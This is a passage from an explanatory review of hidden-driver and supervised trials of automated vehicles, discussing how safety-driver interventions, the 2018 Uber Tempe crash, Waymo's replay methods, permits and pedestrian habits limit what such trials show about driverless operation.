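The team recruited 34 people, mainly university staff, friends and relatives. Technical problems reduced the sample to 18 men and 14 women, aged 40 on average. They took part in pairs, with one riding as a passenger while the other crossed, and then swapped. The pedestrian stood with their back to a single-lane campus road, turned round when a researcher told them to, walked to the crosswalk and crossed to a central island when they felt ready.

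The car approached at 30 km/h. It began to brake either 40 metres from its stopping point, at about 0.9 m/s², or 20 metres from it, at about 1.7 m/s². In half the runs, a strip of lights on the front bumper was red while the car cruised and green once it slowed, and a screen showed the passenger a message that the car had detected a pedestrian. The team explained the lights beforehand. After a preliminary run meant to suggest that the car might not stop, participants experienced the four combinations of braking and lights in random order.

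After each run, pedestrians rated their confidence that the car would stop for them, and passengers rated their confidence in the car, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Braking | Lights and screen | Pedestrians who answered 6 or 7 | Passengers who answered 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle, from 40 metres | Off | 15 of 32 | 21 of 32 |
| Gentle, from 40 metres | On | 26 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Harder, from 20 metres | Off | 10 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
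| Harder, from 20 metres | On | 17 of 32 | 16 of 32 |

The lights made pedestrians significantly more confident whether the car braked gently or harder. The screen made passengers significantly more confident only when the car braked harder, perhaps because they had little to worry about in a gentle stop.

The car's log and video showed how far away the car was when the pedestrian entered its lane. When the car braked gently, people stepped in while it was farther away, and the lights increased that distance. The lights did not increase it with harder braking, so pedestrians once again felt safer without crossing sooner. With harder braking, the car was significantly fewer seconds away when people stepped in with the lights on than with them off. The strip stayed red until the car was 20 metres from its stopping point, so some people may have waited for green.

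Both stops were gentler than ordinary city braking, and 21 of the 32 pedestrians called the harder one "adequate" when the lights were off. Passengers felt the harder stop more, and 24 of the 32 rated it as aggressive to some degree.

A more serious limitation is that the software didn't decide to give way. The team had programmed the car to stop at a fixed point, whether or not the pedestrian crossed, so that everyone had the same encounter. The "pedestrian detected" message also came at a fixed distance. The car braked more consistently than a wizard could, but the trial didn't test whether it would have detected a pedestrian or yielded on its own.

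After the trial, 24 of the 32 participants were more confident about meeting an automated vehicle as a pedestrian, seven were as confident as before, and one was less confident. People who have just watched a car stop for them several times would probably answer that way. No group met the same car with its driver in view, so the study can't show whether the visor made a difference.

### Help from the supervisor

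A safety driver can also influence an encounter without taking control, for example by nodding or waving out of habit to a pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb. If safety drivers gestured as often as the drivers in the study that Schwartz and Gronier cite, they would signal the pedestrian to go ahead in about 40 of every 1,000 crossings. A planner should forbid gestures, point a camera at the safety driver, and analyse the crossings with and without any gestures that happen anyway.

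Early braking by the safety driver is harder to prevent, because the driver can't wait to see what the software will do. At 30 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 6 m/s², needs about 18 metres to stop. A driver whose foot is already over the pedal and who reacts in one second needs about 14 metres. The harder-braking car at Alcalá began to slow 20 metres from its stopping point. A safety driver who had not known that it would stop would have had between a quarter and three quarters of a second to see the braking begin before having to act. If the software brakes late, the safety driver will often take over first, so a supervised trial on an open road tends to remove late braking from the data.

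Safety drivers also override software that is too cautious. In a hypothetical example from Waymo, the operator sees that a pedestrian on the sidewalk isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps the car at the same speed. Researchers who don't know about the takeover may record that the automated car didn't slow down, when the software would have done so.

A written rule for taking over reduces these effects. For example, it might require the safety driver to intervene if the car hasn't started to slow by a mark 25 metres from the crosswalk. Different drivers will then step in at roughly the same point, and readers will know which kinds of braking could not have been observed in the trial.

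### What an intervention hides

Once the safety driver takes over, nobody can see what the car would have done next. Leaving those encounters out removes the ones in which the software did worst. Standard survival analysis can include pedestrians who never crossed, but it doesn't solve this problem. It assumes that the reason an observation ended is unrelated to what would have happened later, whereas a safety driver intervenes because something bad seems likely.

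Developers replay interventions in simulation. They give the software the recorded sensor data, let it continue driving from the moment the safety driver took over, and check whether the simulated car touches anyone.

In a hypothetical trial, a team records 1,000 crossings in front of a prototype. The safety driver intervenes in 20 of them, and nobody is hit. If the team counts only actual contacts, it will report none, with an upper confidence limit of about 3 per 1,000 crossings. If it assumes that every intervention prevented a contact, it will report 20 per 1,000.

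In the replay, the simulated car stops in time or passes clear of the pedestrian in 12 of the 20 cases. In the other eight, it hits the pedestrian unless the pedestrian notices that it isn't slowing and stops walking. The times available to do this are 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.3 seconds. A simulated pedestrian who needs one second to notice and stop avoids the car in five of these eight cases and is hit in the other three.

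| How the simulated pedestrian reacts | Contacts in the replay | Rate per 1,000 crossings, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stops within 0.5 seconds | 1 | 1 (0.2 to 5.6) |
| Stops within 1 second | 3 | 3 (1.0 to 8.8) |
| Stops within 1.5 seconds | 5 | 5 (2.1 to 11.7) |
| Doesn't react and follows the recorded path | 8 | 8 (4.1 to 15.7) |

Every row uses the same software and 20 interventions, yet the last estimate is eight times the first. The intervals account for the uncertainty from having only 1,000 crossings, but not the uncertainty about how people react.

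Replaying a pedestrian's recorded path to test what would have happened without the safety driver usually makes the software look worse than it is. If the real pedestrian kept walking because the safety driver braked, the replay has them walk in front of a car that isn't braking, which most people would avoid doing. Sometimes the replay makes the software look better than it is. If a pedestrian jumped back because the safety driver braked sharply, the replay shows them jumping back even though the simulated car didn't give that warning.

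A team can improve on a single assumption about how pedestrians react by using what it knows about each one. If the video shows that someone was looking at a phone, the simulated pedestrian should react late or not at all. If one pedestrian in four doesn't react and the rest react after a second, the expected number of contacts is 4.25 (0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 8). The team should settle these assumptions before it runs the replay and publish the results for several of them.

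### Replay in developers' testing

Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. Schwall and colleagues counted any contact, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. They also added 65,000 miles that the cars drove without an operator in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020.

Of the 47 contacts, 18 really happened and 29 were simulated by replaying events without the operator's intervention. In two of the simulated cases there had also been a real contact, but the one in the replay was worse. Five of the eight most serious events, in which an airbag deployed or would have, were simulated.

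In the replay, 27 interventions led to contact. These were less than 0.1% of the total, so there must have been at least 27,000 interventions, or about one every 225 miles. Waymo counts every switch out of automated mode, and few of these were related to safety. A raw count of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a car is, especially when companies define interventions differently.

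Waymo first compared the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of other road users. Where they overlapped, it replaced the other road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve. Each model gave only one response to a given situation, so the published figures correspond to one row of the table above. In one replay, the Waymo car had stopped in its lane and a wrong-way driver hit it at 29 mph. The researchers assumed that the driver was drunk, drowsy or otherwise impaired and would not swerve. Under a different assumption, the simulation might not have produced a collision.

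Both the models and the car are Waymo's own, so outsiders can't easily check whether the simulated people react realistically. Scarì and colleagues point out that simple models common in this field are known to misrepresent human drivers. However, Waymo ran the replays with the software that was in the car at the time. The latest version would have produced a better score, partly because engineers had already used those interventions to improve it.

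Three of the 47 events involved a pedestrian or cyclist, each of whom bumped into a Waymo car that had already stopped. The 65,000 driverless miles are too few to test whether replay predicts what happens without an operator. At the contact rate of the supervised miles, about half a contact would be expected over that distance, and there was one, when another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo car. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the company's policy of not relying on simulation or real driving alone, and its use of closed-course tests to check the assumptions in its simulations.

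### When the supervisor fails

Replay covers only the mistakes that a safety driver noticed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a safety driver in Tempe, Arizona, missed one, and a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

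| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected the pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 | The software registered an imminent collision but held back from braking for one second |
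| About 1 | The safety driver looked up |
| 0.02 | She began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The software kept reclassifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the safety drivers sometimes encountered people doing so.

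Uber's engineers had built in the one-second delay so that false alarms would not cause emergency stops and the safety driver could take over if the danger was real. They had also programmed the car not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving to avoid radar interference. These choices left the safety driver as the last protection for pedestrians. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

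The safety driver had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On an earlier pass along the same road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough to travel more than 500 metres at 45 mph. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but also blamed the way Uber supervised its staff. Until autumn 2017, each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Supervisors rarely watched the in-car video of safety drivers, even though Uber had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

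People monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails, which psychologists call automation complacency. The safety driver in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. As a prototype improves, its supervisor becomes less likely to notice a failure, so a low number of interventions may be due to good software or an inattentive safety driver. A research team should also check the crossings without an intervention for those where the car came unusually close.

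The safety driver should have no research tasks. The Alcalá team followed this principle, with one person in the driver's seat, one running the software from the back and one instructing the pedestrian. The Department for Transport advises organisers to consider a second safety driver, limit the length of shifts and monitor safety drivers for distraction. Spot checks of the cabin video after every session would have taken Uber little effort, and they take even less in a trial with one car.

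On low-speed shuttles, the attendant may have no steering wheel or pedals. Off public roads, the UK code accepts a supervisor who can only press an emergency stop, provided the vehicle can't exceed 15 mph. Stopping doesn't always prevent a collision. In November 2017, on the first day of a public shuttle service in Las Vegas, a truck reversed slowly into a shuttle that had already stopped. The attendant had pressed the emergency stop, but the hand-held controller that could have moved the shuttle was in a storage compartment. The board's investigators listed the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing cause.

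The operators learned something about shuttles from that collision that they probably would not have learned from a Wizard-of-Oz trial, since the hidden driver would have backed away or sounded the horn. The collision also shows why researchers need to know what controls an attendant had. If the attendant can only stop the vehicle, the log will contain many stops, including some where a driver would have steered round the obstacle.

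### Permits for supervised and driverless trials

California adopted its current automated vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe. Some provisions took effect immediately and others follow in stages.

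Meeting the 50,000-mile requirement gives a fleet experience but doesn't prove that it is safe. At the rate of contacts, both actual and simulated, that Waymo reported for its supervised miles, a fleet would have about a two-in-three chance of covering that distance without a contact. The miles may also include few pedestrians if the roads are quiet.

The law blog Inside Global Tech notes that companies need a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including a new level of automation or new days of operation. A team that plans to add weekend sessions to a trial in California should therefore ask about this before recruiting anyone.

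In the UK, organisers of a supervised trial need no permit. The 2023 text of the government's code requires a roadworthy vehicle, insurance and a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready to take control. The government publishes the code on the web page *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (Department for Transport, 2019), which records that a revision on 24 June 2026 simplified and clarified the requirements for safety drivers, so planners should work from the revised text. The standards body BSI (2026) has also updated PAS 1881, its specification for safety cases, which applies when the safety driver or operator is inside the vehicle.

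Passenger services without a safety driver come under a separate pilot scheme in England, Scotland and Wales. The law firm Jones Day (2026) gives 15 May 2026 as the start date for the regulations on passenger permits. Digital Policy Alert reports that the permits last up to five years and that any safety driver working in a service during the pilot needs a taxi or private hire licence. Universities may therefore need a safety driver with one of these licences for trials that carry passengers, but not for trials that only study people on the pavement.

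Since a 2021 amendment to its Road Traffic Act, Germany has allowed tests on public roads only with approval from the federal motor transport authority and constant supervision by someone on site.

### Which requirements these trials can establish

The following table sorts some of the main requirements for a driverless vehicle, including tasks other than driving, by how much a supervised trial can reveal about them.

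| Requirement | What a supervised trial can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting pedestrians | How often and from how far away the car detects them | Very rare failures |
| Yielding | Whether the car gives way, and where it stops | What happens after an intervention |
| Legible braking | Whether people can tell from the car's movement that it is stopping | Late braking, which safety drivers pre-empt |
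| Communicating with pedestrians | Whether people notice and understand a display | Whether they need it when the driver's seat is empty |
| Passenger emergencies | Very little | Whether passengers can get help, and how fast |
| Stranded cars | How often the car gets stuck | How anyone moves it, and how long that takes |
| Contact with police and firefighters | Very little | Whether they can reach someone and move the car |

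Supervised trials are best suited to testing detection, because the sensors work the same way whoever is in the driver's seat. But the car's log omits anyone it failed to detect, so the team needs a roadside camera or an independent count from the car's video. If the camera shows 1,000 pedestrians and the car detected them all, the miss rate is probably below 0.3%. The team should report separate figures for darkness and rain.

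A trial tests yielding only if the software decides whether to yield, which it did not do at Alcalá. Pedestrians may also make the software's task easier in a supervised trial. Someone reassured by seeing a driver may step out decisively, but in front of an empty seat the same person may start, stop and start again, which is harder for software to predict. A team can have actors hesitate in front of the car on a closed site, where the safety driver can also wait longer before intervening and let the software brake as late as it would on its own.

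Findings about how pedestrians understand the car's braking carry over fairly well to driverless operation, since the car's nose dips the same way with or without a person behind the wheel. Findings about communication carry over only partly. Pedestrians who misread a light display in a supervised trial will probably misread it on a driverless car too, but if they cross happily when the display is off, that may be because they can see a driver. The visor used at Alcalá hid the driver's face, but participants still knew someone was behind it.

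A safety driver deals with most other problems before the car's own systems or remote staff have to. When a car is stuck behind a parked van, for example, the safety driver drives round it. The company can still use the log to count how often this happens, which helps it decide how many remote staff it needs. If safety drivers free a stuck car five times in 10,000 miles, a driverless fleet that covers 10,000 miles a day on similar roads should have about five stranded cars a day. The log can't show how long each would block the road.

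Trials with a safety driver provide even less evidence about emergencies, because a passenger who feels ill will tell the person in the front seat, and a police officer will knock on that person's window. Under California's new rules, a company must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, give them a way to override the automation, and direct its cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. A supervised trial tests none of these arrangements unless the organisers stage a drill in which the safety driver stays silent and remote staff must answer. The Department for Transport has written separate guidance for emergency crews on pilot vehicles without a safety driver. A drill with a local fire service could time each step, including how long firefighters take to find the contact number on the car, but the passenger would still know that the safety driver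 could help.

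## Whether the findings hold when nobody is at the wheel

Habibovic and colleagues acknowledged at the end of their 2016 paper that they could not prove the Wizard-of-Oz method was valid, because there was no real system to compare it with. They had assumed that people would behave in much the same way around a disguised car as around an automated one, and they asked whether human drivers, who vary in ways a computer might not, were a good enough stand-in.

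That comparison is now possible. According to Waymo figures published by IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers, the company's miles without a human driver in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco they rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, and in Los Angeles they reached 5 million in 2024. Waymo reports in a letter to a California regulator that the state extended its permission in November 2025 to more areas, including San Diego and Sacramento.

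Public evidence on how pedestrians behave around driverless cars is much more limited than the evidence from cars with a hidden driver. It consists largely of press reports, interviews and public complaints, which show what can happen but not how often.

### The missing comparison

The best test would compare the same fleet with and without a safety driver, on the same streets and with the same software. No team seems to have published such a comparison.

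The nearest substitute compares a test car with the traffic around it. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used Argoverse 2, a public collection of 250,000 eleven-second traffic recordings from six American cities. They treated the recording car, which had conspicuous sensors, as automated and every other vehicle as human-driven. They selected risky encounters in which a pedestrian's path and a vehicle's path overlapped, and trained a separate computer model of pedestrian behaviour for each kind of vehicle.

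Pedestrians reacted sooner to the test car and crossed more slowly in front of it. In model-generated encounters, they also gave way to it more often and had fewer conflicts with it. This suggests people are more careful around a car that looks like a prototype, but it doesn't show the effect of an empty driver's seat, since test cars on public streets normally carry a safety driver. Pedestrians may also have been responding to how the test car drove. The measured reaction times could also be affected by differences in position data, because the test car knew its own position precisely but had to estimate the positions of other vehicles with its sensors.

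A company that already has permission to run its cars empty could do a much better study. During randomly chosen half-hours, an employee would sit in the driver's seat and watch the road without gesturing. Because the car can legally drive itself, the employee wouldn't need to supervise, and interventions would not cut encounters short. The software would drive the same way whether the seat was occupied or empty, so only what pedestrians saw would change. Roadside cameras would record when people stepped into the road, and the researchers coding the video should not see the driver's seat. They would also need to know when a car had passengers, because a pedestrian may take a person in the front passenger seat for a supervisor.

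Suppose 10% of pedestrians hesitate when someone is at the wheel and 15% when nobody is. Detecting that difference takes about 680 pedestrians in each condition if they all act independently. But people who cross in the same half-hour share the same weather, crowd and traffic, so the number has to be multiplied by:

1 + (pedestrians per half-hour − 1) × correlation within a half-hour

With 20 pedestrians per half-hour and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each condition needs about 1,330 pedestrians, or 67 half-hours. That is more people than any of the hidden-driver trials filmed, but not many for a robotaxi fleet in a busy district.

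Adding a third car would test the Wizard-of-Oz method. A driver disguised as a car seat would drive the same model on the same streets, using speeds and braking points from the fleet's logs. If pedestrians treated this car and the empty one alike, researchers would have the evidence that Habibovic and colleagues could not get in 2016, at least for those streets and that driving style. Jenness and colleagues used a similar design on Maryland highways for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, changing one car's appearance between drives.

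Researchers without a company's help could film the same crosswalks before and after an operator removes its safety drivers. But in the meantime the software would change and residents would get used to the cars. Filming a second area where the safety drivers stay would help separate those changes from the effect of removing the drivers, provided both areas received the same software.

### Whether people cross normally

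The Stanford researchers expected most pedestrians to behave normally in front of a driverless car. In 2020, *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* concluded that there was no consensus. It contrasted the Swedish pedestrians' discomfort with the near-normal crossing at Stanford and Delft, but pedestrians can feel uncomfortable and still cross normally. The 20-person virtual-reality experiment summarised in *Wait or cross?* is harder to reconcile with the Stanford prediction, because participants who thought the vehicles were automated were less likely to cross.

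In real services, software decides whether the car gives way to a pedestrian, a complication that the trials did not cover. In most of the crossing trials, the car gave way at least half the time, and at Nottingham it gave way to everyone. According to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, the Washington Post writer Geoffrey Fowler recorded over a dozen Waymo cars in one week that did not stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. He would step out, look at the car and wait to see whether it would stop. Waymo's representatives told him that the software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

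Fowler's caution may be part of the reason some cars didn't stop. Software that predicts movement may predict that someone who steps out and then waits isn't going to cross. The car drives on, and the pedestrian learns to be even more careful next time. A wizard would probably recognise that the person was checking, and stop. So if an empty driver's seat makes people hesitate, their hesitation may change how the car drives, and a trial with scripted braking can't detect this. Fowler's recordings are weak evidence of how often this happens, because a count of failures doesn't show how many Waymo cars stopped or how human drivers behave at the same crosswalk.

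The cars' driving also changes from year to year. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a Waymo director says the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive become disruptive. One pedestrian said he was "taken off guard" when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it, and he guessed, correctly, that the company had changed the programming. Any study of how people cross in front of driverless cars should therefore report the month and, if possible, the software version.

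### The driver's acknowledgement

Pedestrians often say they will miss drivers' signals. The 14 people in Schwartz and Gronier's focus groups stressed these signals, and for driverless cars they liked the idea of a green crossing projected onto the road. Their opinions were about cars they were asked to imagine.

Mlynář, Eden and Evéquoz (2023), in *Stopping Aside*, studied eight hours of video from self-driving shuttles in the old town of Sion, Switzerland. The shuttles ran at up to 20 km/h with an operator on board. One street was 2.4 metres wide and the shuttle 2.1 metres, so a pedestrian coming the other way had to wait at the end. In 35 cases in the video, people stopped and stood aside to let the shuttle pass, and the operator often thanked them with a wave or a smile.

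Mlynář and colleagues conclude that the shuttle and its operator took part in traffic as a single unit. Pedestrians who stood aside were being polite to a person who could return the courtesy. The film can't show how often operators gave thanks, because the researchers chose the 18 cases they analysed closely partly for the operator's response. It also can't show whether people would stop standing aside for a shuttle with no operator. A town that removes its operators could find out by counting how many pedestrians give way before and after.

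Companies have replaced part of what a driver communicates. Waymo (2024) describes icons on the roof sensor dome of its cars that show pedestrians when the car is yielding to them, as a driver would by nodding. The icons do not replace the thanks that operators in Sion gave to pedestrians who had waited for the vehicle.

### Patience with odd driving

The Stanford pedestrians were lenient with a car that crept and lurched, but residents who live with real driverless cars have often been less forgiving. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analyses public comments, including complaints that the cars are erratic, run stop signs and "outright fail to yield to pedestrians in crosswalks". People who are content rarely write in, so the comments can't show what most residents think. But they show that leniency at a first encounter on a campus is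 a poor guide to how people react to a commercial service on their own street.

Riders also notice odd driving. One user quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) recalled a car that stood still for more than 30 minutes because it kept letting others go first.

Hidden-driver trials may also have underestimated how oddly driverless cars would drive. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, Brown (2024) describes driverless cars that stop dead when they encounter a problem. He argues that people use a car's movement to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. He and two colleagues had analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars (University of Copenhagen, 2023). In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he says that computers still struggle with this kind of interaction.

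A wizard has spent years learning to communicate through a car's movement. Unless the script forbids it, a driver disguised as a car seat will edge forward to claim a gap or slow early to invite someone across, and pedestrians will understand. The Stanford driver moved badly on purpose, but a person still chose those movements. People may therefore have found the disguised cars easier to deal with than software that stops for no visible reason. The YouTube footage can't show how common such stops are, since people tend to post the strange moments.

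### Playing with the car, blocking it and attacking it

Some pedestrians played with the disguised cars. Large and colleagues cite a hidden-driver trial in Mexico in which people tested what the car's sensors could detect. The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public’s Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles* reports that some people in Mexico City nudged their friends towards the car or walked in front of it. Others were alarmed, and one said, "We were trying to run away from it."

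Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, describe several incidents, from playful to aggressive, in road studies with a hidden-driver car. They call this behaviour "griefing", online gamers' word for harassing other players. They published video of it, which they believed to be the first publicly available, and proposed design principles for dealing with it.

As predicted, some people have interfered with the cars of driverless services, but the trials missed one of the main motives. NorCal Public Media's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* describes protests in San Francisco in 2023 against a commercial service whose cars had blocked crosswalks and bike paths. People who see a research car once have no reason to protest against it. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo car. A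 hidden driver would have tried to drive away or get out, so no trial of this kind could show what happens when a crowd attacks an empty car.

Automated vehicles also provoke hostility for reasons other than an empty driver's seat. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* cites a 2018 newspaper report about a slashed tyre and a pointed gun in the Phoenix area, where most of Waymo's vans still carried safety drivers.

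Other drivers take advantage of the cars in a milder way. A robotaxi user in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* said that the car "doesn't dare to compete for lanes or cut in", so other drivers cut in front of it. A short trial with few encounters would miss this response to cautious driving.

A supervisor on board can also encourage people to test a vehicle. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 people each walk 20 times across the path of a small automated vehicle. It moved at 0.2 metres per second, so participants had to take tiny steps to match. The software did not always give way. When a collision was possible, it chose every half-second whether to keep its speed or halve it, using a game-theory model in which each side gains by making the other yield. A person in the vehicle held down a handle that cut the motors when released.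 Participants had read that this person would abort any crossing that put them in danger.

The operator made three emergency stops in the 540 crossings. In each case, the participant said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. The model also gives a measure of how little people feared the vehicle, expressed as the delay a person would accept to avoid a collision. The value that best fitted their behaviour was three seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect something like millions of seconds in real traffic. They think that participants were mainly avoiding an uncomfortable closeness. Knowing that someone would stop the vehicle probably also made participants bolder.

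Three people's accounts of what they would have done are weak evidence, but they point to a possible bias in supervised trials. Some people may test a vehicle because they trust the person on board to stop it, while others may test an empty car because there is nobody in it to offend. A trial with a safety driver therefore can't predict even whether testing will become more or less common without one.

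Trials are also too small to measure rare attacks. Waymo's cars covered about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. At a rate of one attack every 100,000 miles, they would have been attacked nearly 400 times. The hidden-driver van in Arlington covered about 1,800 miles, so at the same rate it would have had less than a 2% chance of being attacked.

### When the novelty wears off

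Nearly all the pedestrians in hidden-driver trials were meeting a driverless car for the first time, or thought they were. Experience seems to change both attitudes and behaviour. *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports that cyclists who had already encountered a self-driving shuttle were more positive about it but less inclined to give way to it. A planner who measured only their attitudes would therefore underestimate how often the shuttle would have to stop.

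Soni and Fox describe how, if a vehicle stops for everyone, people could learn that they can always push in front, and the vehicle would make little progress. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem. *Pedestrians and cyclists perceptions of and behavioral responses to driverless cars* (2024), which draws on a survey of how people expect to behave, raises a similar concern that some pedestrians will jaywalk more if they expect the cars to slow down. People may not predict their own behaviour accurately, but the mechanism is plausible because it requires only repeated experience of a car that yields.

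Pedestrians and companies adjust to each other. A company that finds its cars too easy to block can make them more assertive, as Waymo has done. Pedestrians who have learned to step out confidently may then be surprised, like the man in The Wall Street Journal. First encounters in a trial can't show how either group adapts.

In *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024), a rare long-term study of one place, researchers drove a small electric vehicle around a university campus every week for 14 months. They think the long period may have reduced the novelty effect. But a driver was on board, and they acknowledge that pedestrians might want different distances and timings with a fully automated vehicle. They also suspect that the peaceful campus made people think well of the vehicle.

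Driverless taxis make habit easier to study. A team could film crosswalks in a district that has had the service for years and in one where it has just begun, both using the same cars and software, and ask pedestrians how often they have seen the taxis. Ideally, the team would film both districts again a year later, because they may have differed before the taxis arrived.

### Place, company and speed

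In *¡Vamos!*, Currano, Park and colleagues (2018) tested whether location affects how pedestrians react. They drove a car with a costumed driver towards 113 pedestrians in Mexico City and 81 in Colima, a smaller city near the Pacific coast, and recorded whether and where people crossed, whether they changed pace and how they looked at the car. People in Mexico City tended to keep walking at the same speed and were more likely to cross in front of the car, while people in Colima were more likely to stop when they met it.

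The difference between the two cities may reflect attitudes to automation, since The Drive reports that people in Colima were more sceptical. But pedestrians in a huge, crowded city may also keep walking in front of any car. Only a comparison with ordinary cars in both cities can show how much of the difference comes from the empty driver's seat.

Li and colleagues made that kind of comparison in a field study of 130 people in the Netherlands, and found that pedestrians changed their behaviour around the hidden-driver car. Groups looked at the seemingly driverless car for longer than people walking alone did, but looked at a normal car for less time.

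One possible explanation is that friends in front of an ordinary car keep talking and rely on each other to watch the road, whereas a car with no driver gives them something to talk about. Whatever the reason, a trial that tests participants one at a time will miss the effect of group size. In street trials, coders should record group size, and the analysis should allow the car's effect to differ between groups and people on their own.

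The influence of other pedestrians is easier to control in virtual reality. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) surrounded each participant with virtual pedestrians. The virtual pedestrians stepped out one second after the car had stopped in some trials, and while it was 25 metres away and had not begun to brake in others.

Li and colleagues followed their street study with an online one, in which 101 people watched videos of hidden-driver cars. Fewer of them believed that the car was driving itself than in the street study. Of the factors tested, which included the car's characteristics and the viewers' feelings, only noticing that there was no driver significantly predicted this belief. This suggests that adding props to the car is a poor substitute for hiding the driver in a costume, though props could have a modest effect that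 a sample of 101 missed. Some people may also have reported an empty seat because they had already decided that the car was automated.

Large and colleagues note that most hidden-driver research has been done in North America. Many of the trials elsewhere, including their own, took place on university campuses, where people are younger than average and used to seeing experiments. The finding that most people cross calmly therefore comes mainly from places where people are most likely to do so.

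The trials' low speeds also limit the findings. If a pedestrian takes half a second longer to work out whether a car with no driver will stop, a car travelling at the 7 to 12 km/h of the Swedish trials comes 1 to 1.7 metres closer in that time, while a robotaxi at 40 km/h comes about 5.5 metres closer. Pedestrians have good reason to be more cautious at the higher speed, but hardly any of the hidden-driver trials have tested whether they are.
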